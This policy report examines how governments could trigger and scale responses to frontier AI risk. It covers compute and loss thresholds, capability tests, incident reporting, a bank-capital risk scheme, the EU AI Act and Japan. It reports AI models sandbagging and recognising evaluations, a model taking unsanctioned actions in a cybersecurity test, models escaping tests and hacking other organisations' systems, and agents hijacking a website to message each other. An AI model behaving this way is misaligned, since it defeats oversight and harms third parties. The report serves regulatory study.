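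California and New York already combine the two approaches by basing their heavier duties on both a company's revenue and its training compute. Revenue seems a worse test than spending, because a well-funded developer may train very capable models for years before it sells much.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal for company-based coverage gives a government a way to choose whom to watch, but it can't trigger a response. A firm's budget doesn't show which of its models has become dangerous, or when, so a government would still need other signals to decide when to act.

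### Perplexity as a yardstick

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by how well they predict text. A developer gives a model text it has not seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that came next. Log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so a lower score is better. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a 37% chance would score 0.99, and one that always gave it a 47% chance would score 0.76.

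According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70.

Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, similarly called on 30 November for safeguards before each step up in intelligence.

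Loss has an advantage over compute as a signal because it reflects improvements in pretraining efficiency. A developer that finds a more efficient way to pretrain a model will get a lower loss from the same number of operations. Loss is also available before reinforcement learning begins.

A model's pretraining loss reflects only the first stage of its training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although they are almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training and the move to reasoning models. A government that watched only the loss would have seen very little progress from 2023 to late 2025. Mowshowitz also noted that companies divide text into tokens differently and use different data, which makes their losses hard to compare.

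Anthropic replied on 4 December. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The main one is that large gains can leave loss unchanged. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

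| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also objects that once the limit existed, developers could alter their training so that the loss figure got worse while the model stayed just as capable. They would lose almost nothing by doing this. They might put more effort into reinforcement learning too, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk that models will act against human intentions. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news account, reports that Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and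 has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If so, a badly chosen trigger could make models more dangerous by pushing developers towards reinforcement learning.

Kaplan would also track how capable a model is after all its training, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. These measurements could support Amodei's proposal that developers wait a set time after training a frontier model before using it to build a stronger one.

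Anthropic's loss curve runs from the first Claude model to three unreleased ones, dated August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model on sale, according to 机器之心. Outsiders can compare the curve's shape, but not its height, with OpenAI's, because each company measures loss on its own data. They also have to trust that each company measured its loss properly.

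A government could still usefully treat an unusually low loss as an early signal to test a model soon. But a high loss would not justify skipping the tests, since reinforcement learning might still make the model very capable.

### How fast the field is moving

The same data can show whether progress is speeding up. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from GPT-4's score of 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken about seven years at the old rate, but would take a year at the new one.

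Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives a different date for the acceleration. The best score on Epoch's capability index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared and developers turned to reinforcement learning. This speed-up hardly shows in OpenAI's losses. A government tracking the rate of progress should therefore use more than one measure, including at least one that covers all of training.

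Faster progress in AI capabilities can give very early warning, because officials can see it before anyone has built a dangerous model. False alarms come mostly from measurement. OpenAI tested its models on a fixed set of data from its own codebase and admits that the set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the apparent acceleration is an artefact, although thezvi doubts that it is. Capability scores also have no natural unit. A rise of five points might matter enormously at one level and barely at another, so whether progress is "twice as fast" depends partly on how the index spaces its scores.

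Faster AI progress would be a good reason to test all models more often and shorten the reporting deadlines, but a weak reason to withdraw a particular model from sale, because it doesn't single out any one model.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Capability evaluations are closer to what governments worry about. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an assessment for biological weapons in which novices simulate the main steps, some with access to a model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates is an estimate of how much the model would help a real attacker. Developers' safety frameworks set the trigger beforehand, such as a model's ability to help people with basic technical training build and use such a weapon.

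Testing gives a later warning than tracking compute, because testers need a model to test. But they can start on versions from partway through training. A government that wants to catch risks from internal deployment would need results before staff start using the model widely. The tests also need to be repeated, because a developer may add reinforcement learning or new tools months later, and the earlier results would then describe a weaker system.

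False alarms arise because a simulation leaves out much of what makes an attack difficult, such as obtaining materials without attracting attention. They can also arise when testers switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do, because the version on sale would refuse the same requests. This second kind of alarm is still useful because it shows how much depends on the safeguards.

Misses are more worrying. Testers may not find the best way to prompt a model, or may run out of time. They may also run out of hard tasks, as METR did with Mythos 5.

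### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell when they are being tested and behave differently. Some can also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Mehta cites work from 2024 showing that frontier models can sandbag on evaluations they recognise and can scheme against their instructions. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that the best models of that year could distinguish tests from real use at rates well above chance, though not as well as people could. The problem persists and is central to the disagreement between AISI and Anthropic over the models that followed Mythos 5.

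A model that hides its abilities will look safer than it is every time, so running many tests won't even out the error the way it tends to with ordinary measurement error. The error may also grow as models improve, since a more capable model will probably be better at recognizing a test.

If a model completes a dangerous task in a test, it can do the task, and a government has good grounds to act. But a failed test doesn't show that the model is unable to do the task, because it may not have tried. Evaluations are therefore better for deciding when to tighten restrictions than when to lift them. Before relying on a reassuring result, officials should look for another kind of evidence, such as the model's record in ordinary use or tests by people with access to its internal workings.

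Developers also have an incentive to get low test scores. A company that loses sales when its model crosses a threshold has little reason to look hard for the best prompts. A short, unimaginative round of testing will produce a low score even if nobody cheats.

### Incidents

Incidents are the most concrete evidence, but they arrive last. They show what a model did to real systems, so developers cannot dismiss them as laboratory results. Waiting for incidents can be a reasonable policy for harms that start small and recur, but it is a bad policy when the first serious event could be a catastrophe.

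Whether an event counts as a signal depends on the legal definition. In July 2026 OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Herbosch (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the EU's AI Act, but warns that future ones may not be. California's SB 53 did not cover it, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

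Governments could count near misses as incidents, as aviation authorities do. This broader definition would produce more false alarms, but they would do little harm if a report led only to questions. Governments could keep a narrower definition for severe responses.

A government that receives reports from several companies can see patterns that no single company can, such as a shared weakness. Mehta suggests an alert when the same kind of jailbreak works on systems at two or more companies within one reporting period, or when several companies' systems cross a dangerous-capability threshold at about the same time.

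### Estimated risk and the lesson of bank capital

A government wants to know how likely a model is to cause serious harm and how severe that harm would be. Compute and test scores are indirect measures of this risk. A risk estimate combines a model's capabilities with its safeguards, its users and the systems it can reach, so it differs between a powerful model in a sealed laboratory and the same model with access to millions of computers.

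Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants can set numerical limits on risk because they have decades of data on failures. Frontier AI has no such record. California and New York define how large an event must be to count as a catastrophe, but they set no limit on its acceptable probability. Estimates can also be right for fragile reasons, as METR found when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October.

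Mehta proposes a scheme for estimating risk from internal deployment, borrowed from Basel III, the international banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Basel III makes banks fund themselves with more of their owners' money when they hold riskier loans. Under Mehta's scheme, developers would have to put stronger safeguards on riskier models. The scheme takes six ideas from banking:

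| Banking rule | Version for AI |
|---|---|
| More capital for riskier assets | More testing and stronger controls for riskier models |
| Stricter rules for the most important banks | Stricter rules for the most important AI companies |
| Extra capital during lending booms | Tighter controls when AI progress surges |
| Standard public disclosures | Reports on compute, test results and incidents |
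| "Living wills" for failing banks | Plans for shutting down or retiring a model |
| Technical expertise at central banks | A government unit that can check companies' claims |

The main formula estimates how much damage a model could do if it went wrong:

Effective Compute-at-Risk = compute × autonomy × reach

Compute is the number of operations used in training. Autonomy runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system in the industry so far. Reach also runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how many users and systems the model could affect, relative to the most widely deployed model. A completely isolated model would have a reach of zero, so Mehta sets a minimum reach for very capable models in case someone later connects them to other systems.

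Mehta describes an imaginary Model X, which about 400 researchers use inside a company. Its training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It has broad access to tools but can't release software by itself, so its autonomy is 0.70. Its reach is 0.15, higher than an isolated model's, because it can write to a system that feeds the company's products. Multiplying the training operations by autonomy and reach gives 3.15 × 10²⁵, which is below the strictest tier's threshold of 5 × 10²⁵.

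But the company has disclosed only part of what X can use, so autonomy could be from 0.55 to 0.85 and reach from 0.10 to 0.25. The scheme takes the highest value of each, which gives about 6.4 × 10²⁵ and puts X in the strictest tier. Companies that reveal less get worse scores, which gives them a sensible incentive to disclose more.

Next comes testing. Each hour counts according to how independent the testers are and how much access they have:

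| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours, and X falls well short despite 1,680 hours of work before weighting. It also scores 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75, on a test of whether its safe behaviour holds up under pressure. The company must therefore restrict X's network access, suspend its connection to the product system until an independent audit, add no users or tools, and arrange more independent testing.

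The result depends heavily on the weights, which Mehta describes as placeholders. If the company's own testers had an independence weight of 0.7 instead of 0.3, the total would be 1,068 and X would pass. Even at 0.3, a company could reach 1,000 with its own staff alone by having them test for about 3,300 hours, which is less than two people's work for a year. A separate minimum for independent hours would prevent this.

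A bigger difficulty is that the formula starts from training compute. Mehta specifies "effective" compute, which could in principle account for better algorithms, but in the example it is just the figure the company discloses. Suppose another model had X's autonomy and reach but took just under 10²⁶ operations to train, as most of the year's Claude models did. However capable it was, even on the highest assumptions it would score about 2.1 × 10²⁵, less than half the strictest tier's threshold.

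Mehta's surge index has some of the same weakness. It tracks how fast the leading companies' combined score is rising, and requirements tighten for all of them when it rises quickly. Bank regulators do something similar when lending grows unusually fast compared with the economy. But the formula measures autonomy against the current leader, so if every company's models became more autonomous together, their scores might not move. Mehta adds two faster inputs: test results that cross a dangerous-capability threshold, and the trend in benchmarks for autonomous tasks. These would probably provide most of the warning in a surge driven by reinforcement learning. The index would prompt a public decision, which officials would still make themselves.

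Companies would try to improve their scores without reducing the risk, as banks have. Under the latest Basel rules, a bank's own calculation of its risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. Mehta similarly proposes creating standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, publishing each company's own score beside the standard one, and letting auditors examine the difference.

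Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banking has limits. AI capability has no equivalent of a balance sheet that auditors can check, and nobody constantly reprices an AI model's risk as markets do for banks. AI can also change within weeks, whereas lending booms build up over years, so officials have less time to think. The scheme assumes that companies will comply, but the American agencies Mehta has in mind have no power to make them report. Nobody has tried the scheme, and Mehta concedes that it might give false assurance by looking more rigorous than it is.

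The most important difference between financial and AI failures is what can be done afterward. A central bank can lend money to stop a panic from spreading, but Mehta sees no equivalent remedy once a misaligned AI system has spread, so the safeguards have to work beforehand.

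## Setting out the steps, from advice to withdrawal

A trigger is only useful if officials can respond to it proportionately. If their only option is a ban, they will probably do nothing, like the television regulator that Ayres and Braithwaite describe. Governments have about ten measures to choose from, listed here roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Step | What it achieves | Cost to the developer | Can officials undo it? |
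|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Developers learn what officials expect | Staff time | Yes, by revising it |
| Warning to defenders | Likely targets of a new capability can protect themselves | Little, apart from publicity | No, but a mistaken warning mostly wastes effort |
| Public findings | Customers and investors learn about a flaw | Reputation, perhaps sales | Only partly, since a correction gets less attention |
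| Information request | Officials learn what the company already knows | Staff and legal time, some loss of secrecy | They can drop it, but they keep what they learned |
| Ordered audit | Outsiders check the company's claims | Fees, staff time, access to secrets | Same as for a request |
| Required fix | The developer repairs a particular weakness | Engineering time, perhaps a less useful model | Usually |
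| Limits on users | Fewer potential attackers can reach the capability | Lost sales | Yes, within days if the developer hosts the model |
| Suspension | Supply stops while officials investigate | All income from the model in the meantime | Yes, though some customers won't return |
| Withdrawal | Supply ends | Most of what the model would have earned | In law yes, in practice rarely |
| Fine | Refusing the other steps becomes expensive | Money | Yes, a court can cancel it |

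The order is approximate, since a damning public finding can harm a company far more than an unpublicized audit. Fines come last because governments mostly keep them for companies that have refused to do something else. They give companies a reason to take the other steps seriously, but don't themselves make any model safer.

How far officials can undo a step depends on the market as well as the law. A government can lift a suspension within a day, but customers who have spent two months moving to a rival may not come back. A suspension of a few days is therefore much milder than one of a few months, even if both rely on the same legal power.

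Warnings to defenders are unusual because they require nothing of the developer. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that advanced AI can write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) in minutes or hours. Human experts cost far more, and a major vulnerability can sell for over €1 million on the grey market. If attacks are about to become that cheap, hospitals and software companies need to know, even if the model is foreign or someone has already copied it. Attackers can read the warning too, so officials have to be careful about how much detail they include.

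Publishing findings doesn't require legal power over the developer either. Britain's AISI published the results of the cybersecurity test in which Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions, and named the models. It ran the test 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions across ten runs, according to a report carried by Euronext. Anthropic's agent took 17 of them. Customers could then compare the companies, which private letters to each developer would not have allowed. But a developer that dislikes the findings could give AISI less access next time.

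Limiting who can use a model can keep it available to the people who most need it. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose three levels of access. Anyone could use a small teaching model anonymously, researchers and businesses would register to use stronger ones, and only vetted organisations could use the most capable. Toh and Jain intend these levels as standing rules administered by public bodies. A government could also use them as a step in a graduated response, by moving a single model to a more restricted level after a bad test result and back once the developer had improved its safeguards.

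Suspension and withdrawal usually stop a developer from supplying a model to customers, but the developer could go on using it internally. Taking a model off the market therefore does very little if the main worry is that it will escape from the company's own test environment.

### Models with public weights

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch how people use it, cut off a suspicious account, improve the safeguards, or shut the model down. Most of the later steps are orders to do one of these things. As Toh and Jain point out, the developer loses all of these options for any copy of the weights that someone has downloaded.

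If a government orders a fix for a model with public weights, the developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it. If the government orders a withdrawal, the developer can delete its own files and large hosting sites may delete theirs, which would stop some casual users. But anyone who already has the weights can keep running the model and pass it on.

Earlier test results also become less useful. Toh and Jain cite research in which a team undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model Meta had released, for less than $200 of computing. Other researchers did something similar with about a hundred training examples. An evaluation of the original model therefore shows little about the altered versions that people will use. Developers who let customers retrain a hosted model can have the same problem, but they can detect the attempt and cancel the account.

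Once a model's weights are public, officials can still warn defenders, publish findings and fine the developer, but the severe steps no longer work. To keep those steps available, a government would need to test the model before its weights are released, or ask the developer to host it for some months first. Toh and Jain would not allow public weights for the most capable models at all.

Restricting open-weight models would be a real loss, because people can run them privately on their own machines, adapt them to neglected languages and inspect them independently. In 2024 a US government review concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, though it recommended preparing to act as capabilities grew. The case for restriction is good only for models whose misuse could be catastrophic, because the government loses very little by being unable to recall weaker ones.

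### Whom the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act includes most of the steps in the table, and its coverage is tiered. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model, give certain information to authorities and to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

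Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties. They must address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, they must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model. Officials should therefore hear about a model before it goes on sale.

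When the European Commission decides whether to add a model below the compute threshold to the systemic-risk tier, it may consider the model's test results, number of users and access to tools, among other criteria it lists. This only partly solves the problem of very efficient models, because the Commission has to find out about the model first.

A voluntary Code of Practice describes how providers can meet their duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, while Meta was the most prominent company not to (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Commission has said it will trust signatories more and send more information requests to companies that don't sign.

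Providers in the systemic-risk tier must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Code allows five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

OpenAI filed that report after its agents had taken over a dormant website and used it to pass messages to one another. Nobody had shown any measurable harm, so it is hard to say which deadline applied, if either did. The incident happened in the spring and was discovered by outside researchers, not by OpenAI or the AI Office. In September the Commission confirmed that it had the report but would not say when it arrived. The Act does not require the Commission to take any particular step when it receives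 a report, so officials had some information about the incident and could decide for themselves how to respond.

### From an alert to a fine

JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains that Article 88 of the Act gives the Commission sole responsibility for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, which it does through the AI Office. Under Article 89, the AI Office monitors compliance, and businesses that build on a model can complain to it about the provider. Christoph sees central enforcement as an advantage over EU data protection law, which 27 national systems enforce unevenly.

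The providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but for a year the Commission could not enforce them. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require safeguards, have a model restricted or recalled, and impose fines.

The missing year mattered in the spring of 2026, when the EU wanted access to Mythos, Anthropic's model with advanced hacking abilities. A Commission spokesperson could only promise to obtain access "if needed" after August, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The EU got access months later, according to the headline of Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

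**Alerts (Article 90).** A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk tier. The panel must give reasons and describe the facts. The Commission may then use its other powers, after informing a board of national representatives. An alert needs the support of a majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The panel has 60 members, so at least 31 must support it.

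Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission hoped alerts would help it through the year without enforcement powers. But it did not announce the panel's members until 1 June 2026, ten months into that year (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*). The members include Markus Anderljung, who led the 2023 proposal for regulating frontier AI. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, and the European Commission's note on the meeting does not mention an alert.

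**Information requests (Article 91).** The Commission can ask a provider for the documents the Act requires and for anything else it needs to assess compliance, and the provider must reply. Each request must state its purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incomplete or misleading answers.

Under Articles 91 to 93, the AI Office may hold a formal discussion with the provider, called a structured dialogue, before it requests documents, access or changes. Since 2025 it has also held less formal "technical compliance dialogues", which the European Commission calls its "first tool of choice". The later powers are for cases where talking isn't enough, an order very close to that of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid.

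**Evaluations (Article 92).** The AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the documents are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Article 92 allows it to ask for source code as well as ordinary access. According to the law firm CMS, the draft detailed rules also mentioned model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The final rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

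A right of access is useful only if there are enough skilled staff to use it. The Next Web reported that the team responsible for these powers had 36 members when enforcement began. In Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Virkkunen put the AI safety unit at over 40 people and said that most had technical backgrounds. Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 by 2030. METR needed about 27 person-weeks to study one question at one company, so a team of 36 could manage a few investigations of that depth, but not while also reading the replies of every large developer. In November the AI Office was still looking for advice on evaluations inside companies, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

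**Required measures (Article 93).** Article 93 is the part of the Act that can change what happens to a model. The Commission can request three kinds of action:

- steps to comply with the basic duties on documentation and representation in the EU
- safeguards against a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern"
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model

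The Commission has to carry out an evaluation, which could take months, before it can require safeguards. Oddly, the article sets no such condition for having a model withdrawn, beyond the general rule that a measure must be necessary and appropriate. Being able to skip the evaluation would be useful in an emergency. In an ordinary case, a court would probably expect strong evidence for the harsher measure anyway, so the Commission is likely to need an evaluation for either measure.

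A provider can also offer commitments during the structured dialogue. The Commission can then make them legally binding and close the matter, without having to prove that the provider broke the law. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases. Accepting commitments could be the quickest way to get a cooperative company to make a real change, provided they are specific enough to check.

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that 3% would be over €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. This is a far more serious threat than the $1 million fines in California and New York. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the provider's response. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, and Article 94 gives providers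 further procedural rights.

Article 101 sets the same maximum fine, 3% of turnover, for every kind of violation, although Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% for refusing information or access. A company that refuses to withdraw a dangerous model therefore faces the same maximum fine as one that sends misleading documents. The Commission must consider how serious the violation is, so the actual fines would presumably differ. Still, a company whose best model brings in much more than 3% of its turnover might find it cheaper to refuse to withdraw it and pay the fine.

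This helps to explain a disagreement about how strong the Act is. Article 93 lets the Commission request a restriction or recall, but Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told the news service MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models in the European market and that "the height" of its powers is the fine. Scannell is partly right, because the penalty for refusing such a request is a fine. He added that a restriction might not matter if the model stayed available on the internet, which is true of public weights.

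The Commission can also fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that autonomous systems often behave too unpredictably for responsibility to be assigned this way, which they think makes supervision after the event a poor way to manage risk. The developer of the first agent that broke out of a test could have argued that the breakout was unpredictable. That defence would be much less convincing now, because every developer knows it can happen.

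### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission had a case to use its powers on almost as soon as they began. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. Foo (2026) reported for Reuters that both companies had briefed the Commission by 31 July, two days before its powers took effect.

| Date in 2026 | What the Commission did | Time since Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July |
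|---|---|---|
| 31 July | Confirmed that both companies had briefed it | 1 day |
| Week of 24 August | Sent its first formal requests under the Act to some leading developers | About 4 weeks |
| October | Sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests | 9 to 11 weeks |
| Early December | Was assessing the replies, and reportedly preparing formal investigations | About 18 weeks |

In its August requests, the Commission asked developers how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, and said that some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A separate set of requests, sent to more than 30 companies, was about copyright. Some later accounts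 combined the two sets, which makes the safety inquiry sound much broader than it was.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and turned to formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Officials wanted to know more about the break-ins and whether any of the victims were in the EU.

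On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. After four months, the Commission had used informal contact and one formal step, the requests for information. It had not announced an evaluation of either company's models under the Act, any required measures or a fine.

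The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. But it was unclear what would happen if the agency found a serious problem, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

Four months is not especially slow for a new regulator. When the EU's law on large online platforms came into force, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, and against other companies later, but none of those early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph thinks they changed companies' behaviour anyway, because the Commission had shown that it would use its powers. But AI developers move faster than social networks. Anthropic alone produced three new internal models while the Commission was gathering information about what earlier ones had done.

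### Does the Act cover a test environment?

The Commission may not be able to go much further, because the Act exempts research, testing and development on models that a company has not placed on the market. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model that it never released.

A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), explains how the Act's definitions reinforce the exemption. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU for the first time. These definitions suggest that the duties to test a model, secure it and report its serious incidents begin only when it is released.

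There is a reasonable case that the exemption does not apply. It excludes testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that attacks a working website is in the real world, whatever its developer intended. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent gets out. But legislators probably meant the real-world testing exception for deliberate trials, such as testing a product on the public, and it may not extend to an accident.

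The Commission also argues that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and it plans to decide this case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said this was not enough for legal certainty. Lagodinsky thinks the law needs updating if the exemption is that broad. People familiar with the inquiries told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

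The Commission's position would be stronger if a model involved in the tests was also on sale, since the company could hardly deny placing that model on the market. For a model that never left the company, the companies seem to have the better reading of the law's text, though the Commission has the better argument about its purpose. A court may have to decide. If it sides with the companies, the Commission could take every step against models on the market but almost none against the internal models that caused the trouble.

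### Japan's milder approach

Japan has chosen to do without the severe steps. Its AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, mainly encourages AI research and use, and it sets up a headquarters under the prime minister to draw up a national plan. The government can gather information, study cases in which improper use of AI has harmed people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice. Companies have a duty to cooperate, but the Act sets no fines for those that don't. It also doesn't let officials order a fix or take a model off the market, so they would have to rely on other laws, such as those on privacy, copyright or crime.

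The steps in this approach are cheap and easy to reverse. Companies also have little reason to spend months disputing whether the law covers a test environment if it cannot force them to do anything, and a company that wants good relations with Japanese ministries may well follow their advice. The weakness, which Ayres and Braithwaite identified, is that a company that prefers to stall loses very little by doing so. If officials concluded that a popular model was dangerous and its developer disagreed, they could say so publicly, but to go further they would have to find another law or ask parliament for a new one.

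Japan and the EU differed less in practice in 2026 than their laws suggest. By early December the Commission had mostly asked OpenAI and Anthropic questions, which Japanese officials can also do. But when the Commission found the information the companies volunteered insufficient, it could demand answers and fine them for misleading ones, whereas Japanese officials would have had to ask again.

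## Deciding when to move up or down

When a trigger is met, a law can require officials to take the corresponding step, make it the default unless they find a good reason not to, or treat the trigger only as information and leave the decision to their judgement. The EU's AI Act mostly takes the third approach.

A trigger that forces officials to take the step is the fastest option, and a company gains little by lobbying them. But officials must then act on false alarms too, and they may have no legal instructions for a danger that the trigger doesn't measure. Officials who can use their own judgement handle unusual cases better, but they often wait, especially when the evidence is incomplete. A presumption in favour of the step means that whoever wants to do nothing has to argue for it.

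How much evidence to require depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose that suspending a harmless model for two weeks would cost $200 million, and that failing to suspend a dangerous one would cost $20 billion. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, suspension is the better bet when:

p × $20 billion > (1 − p) × $200 million

This holds whenever p is above about 1%. For a withdrawal that would cost $5 billion if it proved unnecessary, p would have to be above 20%. These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate p this precisely for a frontier model, but officials still need much less evidence for a short pause than for a permanent ban. Waiting for better evidence helps only if the evidence arrives before the harm occurs.

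American bank regulators have tried all three arrangements, and American nuclear regulators have used something close to a presumption since 2000.

### Prompt corrective action

During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, many American lenders failed, and critics blamed regulators for acting too late and too gently. In 1991 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, judged that regulators could and should have taken stronger action in 37 of 72 cases. GAO's *Bank Supervision* reported that banks with too little capital were more likely to improve when regulators used their strongest powers. GAO proposed a "tripwire system" that would require forceful action whenever regulators found particular unsafe practices.

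Congress created a tripwire the same year, but tied it mainly to capital. A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if the bank sold everything it owned and paid everyone it owed. Losses use up capital before they reach depositors or the government fund that insures them. The U.S. Code's *Prompt corrective action* section requires regulators to act to resolve a bank's problems at the least long-term cost to that fund.

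Regulators put each bank into one of five categories. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gives the thresholds in *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013). The table lists them as they stood in June 2026, with the main consequences.

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity | Leverage | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more | None |
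| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits obtained through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% | A plan to restore capital, normally within 45 days |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% | Stronger orders, such as replacing managers |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | | | | Closure, generally within 90 days |

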